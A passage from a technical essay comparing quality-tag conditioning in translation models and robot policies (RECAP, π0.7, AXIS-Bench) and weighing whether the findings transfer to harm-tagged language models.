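| Better pairs only | 87.0 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |

Human experts agreed that the tags helped. On the full German corpus, they counted 1.43 errors per translation with the top tag and 1.81 without tags. But removing the worse half of the German pairs helped almost as much as tagging. Tagging had a clearer advantage over removal in Japanese, perhaps because that corpus had only 34 million pairs, so removing some did more harm.

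The German results also suggest that a stricter top level adds little here. If Tomani and colleagues recut the groups after filtering, the top tag's share of the original corpus fell from a tenth to a twentieth, and COMET rose by only 0.2.

Requests for other levels also worked, and quality rose with the requested number. For "Needless to say, it was chaos", a request for 0 produced the German for "It was a very nice day", a request for 5 produced the German for "It was chaos", and a request for 9 produced a nearly perfect translation. The grader's scores for individual passages had a correlation of only 0.63 with human judgements on a German benchmark, so even a noisy grader can support several ordered levels.

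Tomani and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 groups, but only with a different method, in which the model writes the tag after its translation as an estimate of the translation's quality. The model produces 1,024 candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest tag, breaking ties by the probability the model assigned to that tag. Automatic scores improved mainly as the number of groups rose from two to five.

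This tests how well tags rank finished translations, which is a different task from responding to a request. Even for ranking, the benefit of more levels is doubtful. The COMET score was between 86.4 and 86.6 with five groups, depending on which symbols served as tags, and 86.5 with ten. Human experts also found more errors in the translations chosen with ten groups (2.07 per translation) than in the ordinary model's (1.81), although COMET had scored the ten-group translations higher. The improvement from two groups to five could likewise be limited to automatic metrics.

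*Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) grades how well web captions match their images and spaces the level boundaries evenly along the score, rather than making the groups equal in size.

### Two labels for robot actions

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a binary tag in 2025 and a richer set of tags in 2026. Its models take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. The 2025 method, RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe, labels each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. For a stretch of 50 time steps, the advantage is

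$$A=\sum_{i=t}^{t+49}r_i+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Here $r_i$ is −1 for every step, and $V(o_t)$ is minus the number of remaining steps that a second model predicts from the robot's observation at time $t$. Suppose that 50 steps of folding a shirt reduce the predicted remaining time from 300 steps to 240. The advantage is −50 − 240 + 300, or 10, because the robot saved ten steps compared with the earlier prediction.

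A training example gets the text "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. At test time the robot always gets the positive tag. The second model sorts its estimates into 201 bins, so the researchers had a fine-grained score but chose to pass on only one bit of it.

They controlled strictness by moving the threshold. About 30% of each task's data counted as positive during pretraining, and usually about 40% during later training. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot did reliably but slowly, they cut the share to 10%. By the $\log_2(1/p)$ formula, cutting the share from 40% to 10% increases the positive tag's shift from 1.3 to 3.3 bits without adding a tag.

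Amin and colleagues preferred adjusting the threshold to raising the guidance weight, which Frans and colleagues proposed for binary labels. High weights pushed the robot towards the extremes of its learned movements and could make it too aggressive, so they used moderate weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where they helped. But each change to the threshold, unlike a change to the weight, requires new training.

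The complete method, which included new practice data, more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the harder laundry and espresso tasks. In a fixed-data test on simpler laundry, tagging also did much better than weighting the training loss by advantage. Korbak and colleagues saw the same pattern with toxicity. Amin and colleagues didn't test more than two labels.

### From one label to several

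The company's next model, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe, has three kinds of tag:

- Quality is a human rating of the whole attempt from 1 to 5.
- Speed is the length of the attempt in steps, rounded to the nearest 500, which is ten seconds on most of their robots.
- Mistake is a true-or-false label on each segment of the attempt.

At test time, the robot always receives tags for quality 5 and no mistakes. The requested attempt length is the 15th percentile for the task, which is fast but not the fastest on record. This fits the theory of return-conditioned learning, in which requests for very rare outcomes are the least reliable.

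Ai and colleagues explain why they added these tags, but not why quality has five levels. They wanted to train on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, and a model that can't distinguish them tends to average them into mediocre behaviour. To test this, they trained eight laundry-folding models, one with tags and one without on each of the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the data. The tagged models kept improving as the training data included more low-quality attempts, while the untagged ones could get worse.

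This is good evidence for tagging mixed data, but it only compares using all three tags with using none. It can't show whether five quality levels work better than two, or whether the quality tag mattered more than the speed tag.

The new model matched the specialised RECAP models and completed more tasks per hour on diverse laundry and box building. This doesn't show that graded tags are better than binary ones, because the new model trained partly on recordings of the RECAP robots. The source and span of the labels also changed, as did the rest of the training.

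Other robotics teams have kept the binary label. *ROVE* (2026) marks the best 30% of actions as positive. *CLIFT* (2026) also keeps two labels, but it scores actions with a more detailed reward instead of simple success or failure, and it compares each action with others that started from similar scenes. These researchers evidently expected a better score to help more than additional tag values.

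How a tag enters the model may also matter. *ALIGN* (2026) compares two, three and four classes but doesn't test calibrated continuous scores. A separate comparison kept the labels binary and changed how the model received them. On one robot, success was 70% with the label in the text prompt and 83% with the label added at every layer. On another robot, success was 40% with both methods. With 30 trials each, the 13-point gap could be chance, but it is a reason to check the input method before blaming weak control on the number of levels.

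### Levels that a stopwatch can check

The best evidence for graded control in robots comes from Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*. They used fixed rules to score successful attempts on properties such as speed and smoothness, then divided the scores for each property into four equal groups. When they requested a group, the robot's behaviour moved towards it and scored within that group's range.

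That is calibrated control, which SteerLM's toxicity scale didn't achieve. The scores here contain almost no grading error, and every group has plenty of examples. The result suggests that graded tags don't have to have weak middle levels, though it doesn't show how much grading error it would take to weaken them.

Kang and colleagues also added failed attempts as extra low-quality data, and the robot performed worse. Ai and colleagues had benefited from including failures, but they marked mistakes separately. In the four-group scheme, "low quality" would have covered both a slow success and a failure, much as level 5 of the harm rubric covers both threats and leaked addresses.

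### Tags on whole attempts or short stretches

In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) introduced AXIS-Bench, a set of simulated tasks for comparing ways to use quality scores. They pretrained three robot models on 5,000 human demonstrations and fine-tuned them on 24 other tasks. The tags marked five equally common quality levels, and the models always received tag 5 in testing. The paper uses "granularity" to mean the span each tag covers, and the number of levels never changed.

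They measured progress over windows of ten steps, or about two-thirds of a second. A short-span tag depends on how much progress the robot made in one window. A whole-attempt tag depends on the share of windows with any progress at all. Each success rate below comes from 1,200 trials, using a measure of progress that also credits the hand for approaching an object:

| Robot model | No tags | Short-span tags | Whole-attempt tags | Whole minus short, three training runs |
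|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 54.5% | 58.0% | −0.9 ± 8.5 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 5.9% | 8.8% | +24.7 ± 32.6 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 25.8% | 27.8% | +11.4 ± 15.2 |

The last column gives the difference as a percentage of the untagged model's success rate, with the standard deviation across runs. Whole-attempt tags did better in all three rows of the main experiment, and in five of six settings when a second measure of progress is included. But the advantage is only a tendency, because the repeated runs varied by more than the average difference for every model, and the difference reversed direction for π0.5.

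Averaging is an obvious possible explanation. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in single-window scores reflects real differences between demonstrations, and the rest is independent noise, then the share for an average of $m$ windows is

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The demonstrations last about 25 seconds on average, enough for 38 separate windows. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, averaging the windows raises the share to 0.81. Whole-attempt scores correlated moderately with human judgements, between 0.53 and 0.61 on 50 demonstrations.

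But averaging can't be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues also used the scores to filter the data, keeping the better-scoring half and adding no tags. If noise were the main problem with short-span scores, it should have hurt filtering too, but short-span filtering did better in four of six settings and tied in one.

Yan and colleagues suggest that a whole-attempt tag gives the model a consistent context. The request itself may also be a problem with short-span tags. Asking for level 5 throughout means asking for top-fifth progress at every moment, even while the robot carefully closes its gripper, and probably no demonstration looks like that. Filtering involves no such request. RECAP also labels short stretches, but it compares each action with what was expected in that situation, so a slow, careful grasp can still count as positive. An experiment could test this explanation by requesting,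 at each stage of a task, the tag that the best demonstrations had at that stage.

For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues found the opposite, that sentence tags worked better than document tags. A hesitant operator is probably hesitant throughout a demonstration, so averaging over the demonstration helps to identify the hesitancy, but averaging over a document can hide a single insult.

### When tags weren't the best use of the score

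For X-VLA, filtering out poor demonstrations worked better than tagging them in all four matched settings, so tagging isn't always the better choice. Tags also didn't help much on a physical robot, where a π0.5 model pretrained in simulation completed 76 of 240 trials without tags and 78 with them.

Tags did seem useful during fine-tuning. In 15 of 18 comparisons across repeated runs, the tagged models did better when every fine-tuning example also carried tag 5. A tag that never changes gives no information about individual examples, so the benefit may come from keeping the input format the same as in pretraining. A developer of a harm-tagged model could test this with little effort by putting the safest tag before each harmless fine-tuning example.

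After that fine-tuning, X-VLA did better in all three runs when the tag was left out at test time, so its gains from tagged training didn't depend on requesting high quality.

### How far this carries over to harm

Translation and robot control have plenty of good examples for the inputs that users supply. The top tenth of the German corpus contains about 30 million translations, so most ordinary sentences are similar to one that has been translated well. A web corpus also contains plenty of harmless text, but perhaps little of it follows a hostile prompt.

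Success at these tasks is also easier to check than harm. A robot either folds the shirt in time or doesn't, and a clock measures its speed. Translation scores are less certain, but experts can count errors. A harm scale has no equally definite way to tell a 3 from a 4.

A better translation or a smoother movement always gives the user more of what they asked for, so telling a robot to work at quality 5 doesn't make it less helpful. But a harm tag can set safety against helpfulness, as it did for Guo and colleagues, because the safest answer to a harmful request may be a refusal.

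Averages also matter more in translation and robot control than in preventing toxic output. Fewer errors per translation is an improvement even if an occasional sentence comes out badly, whereas toxicity probability depends on the worst output. A tag that works well enough for translation could still do poorly on toxicity probability.
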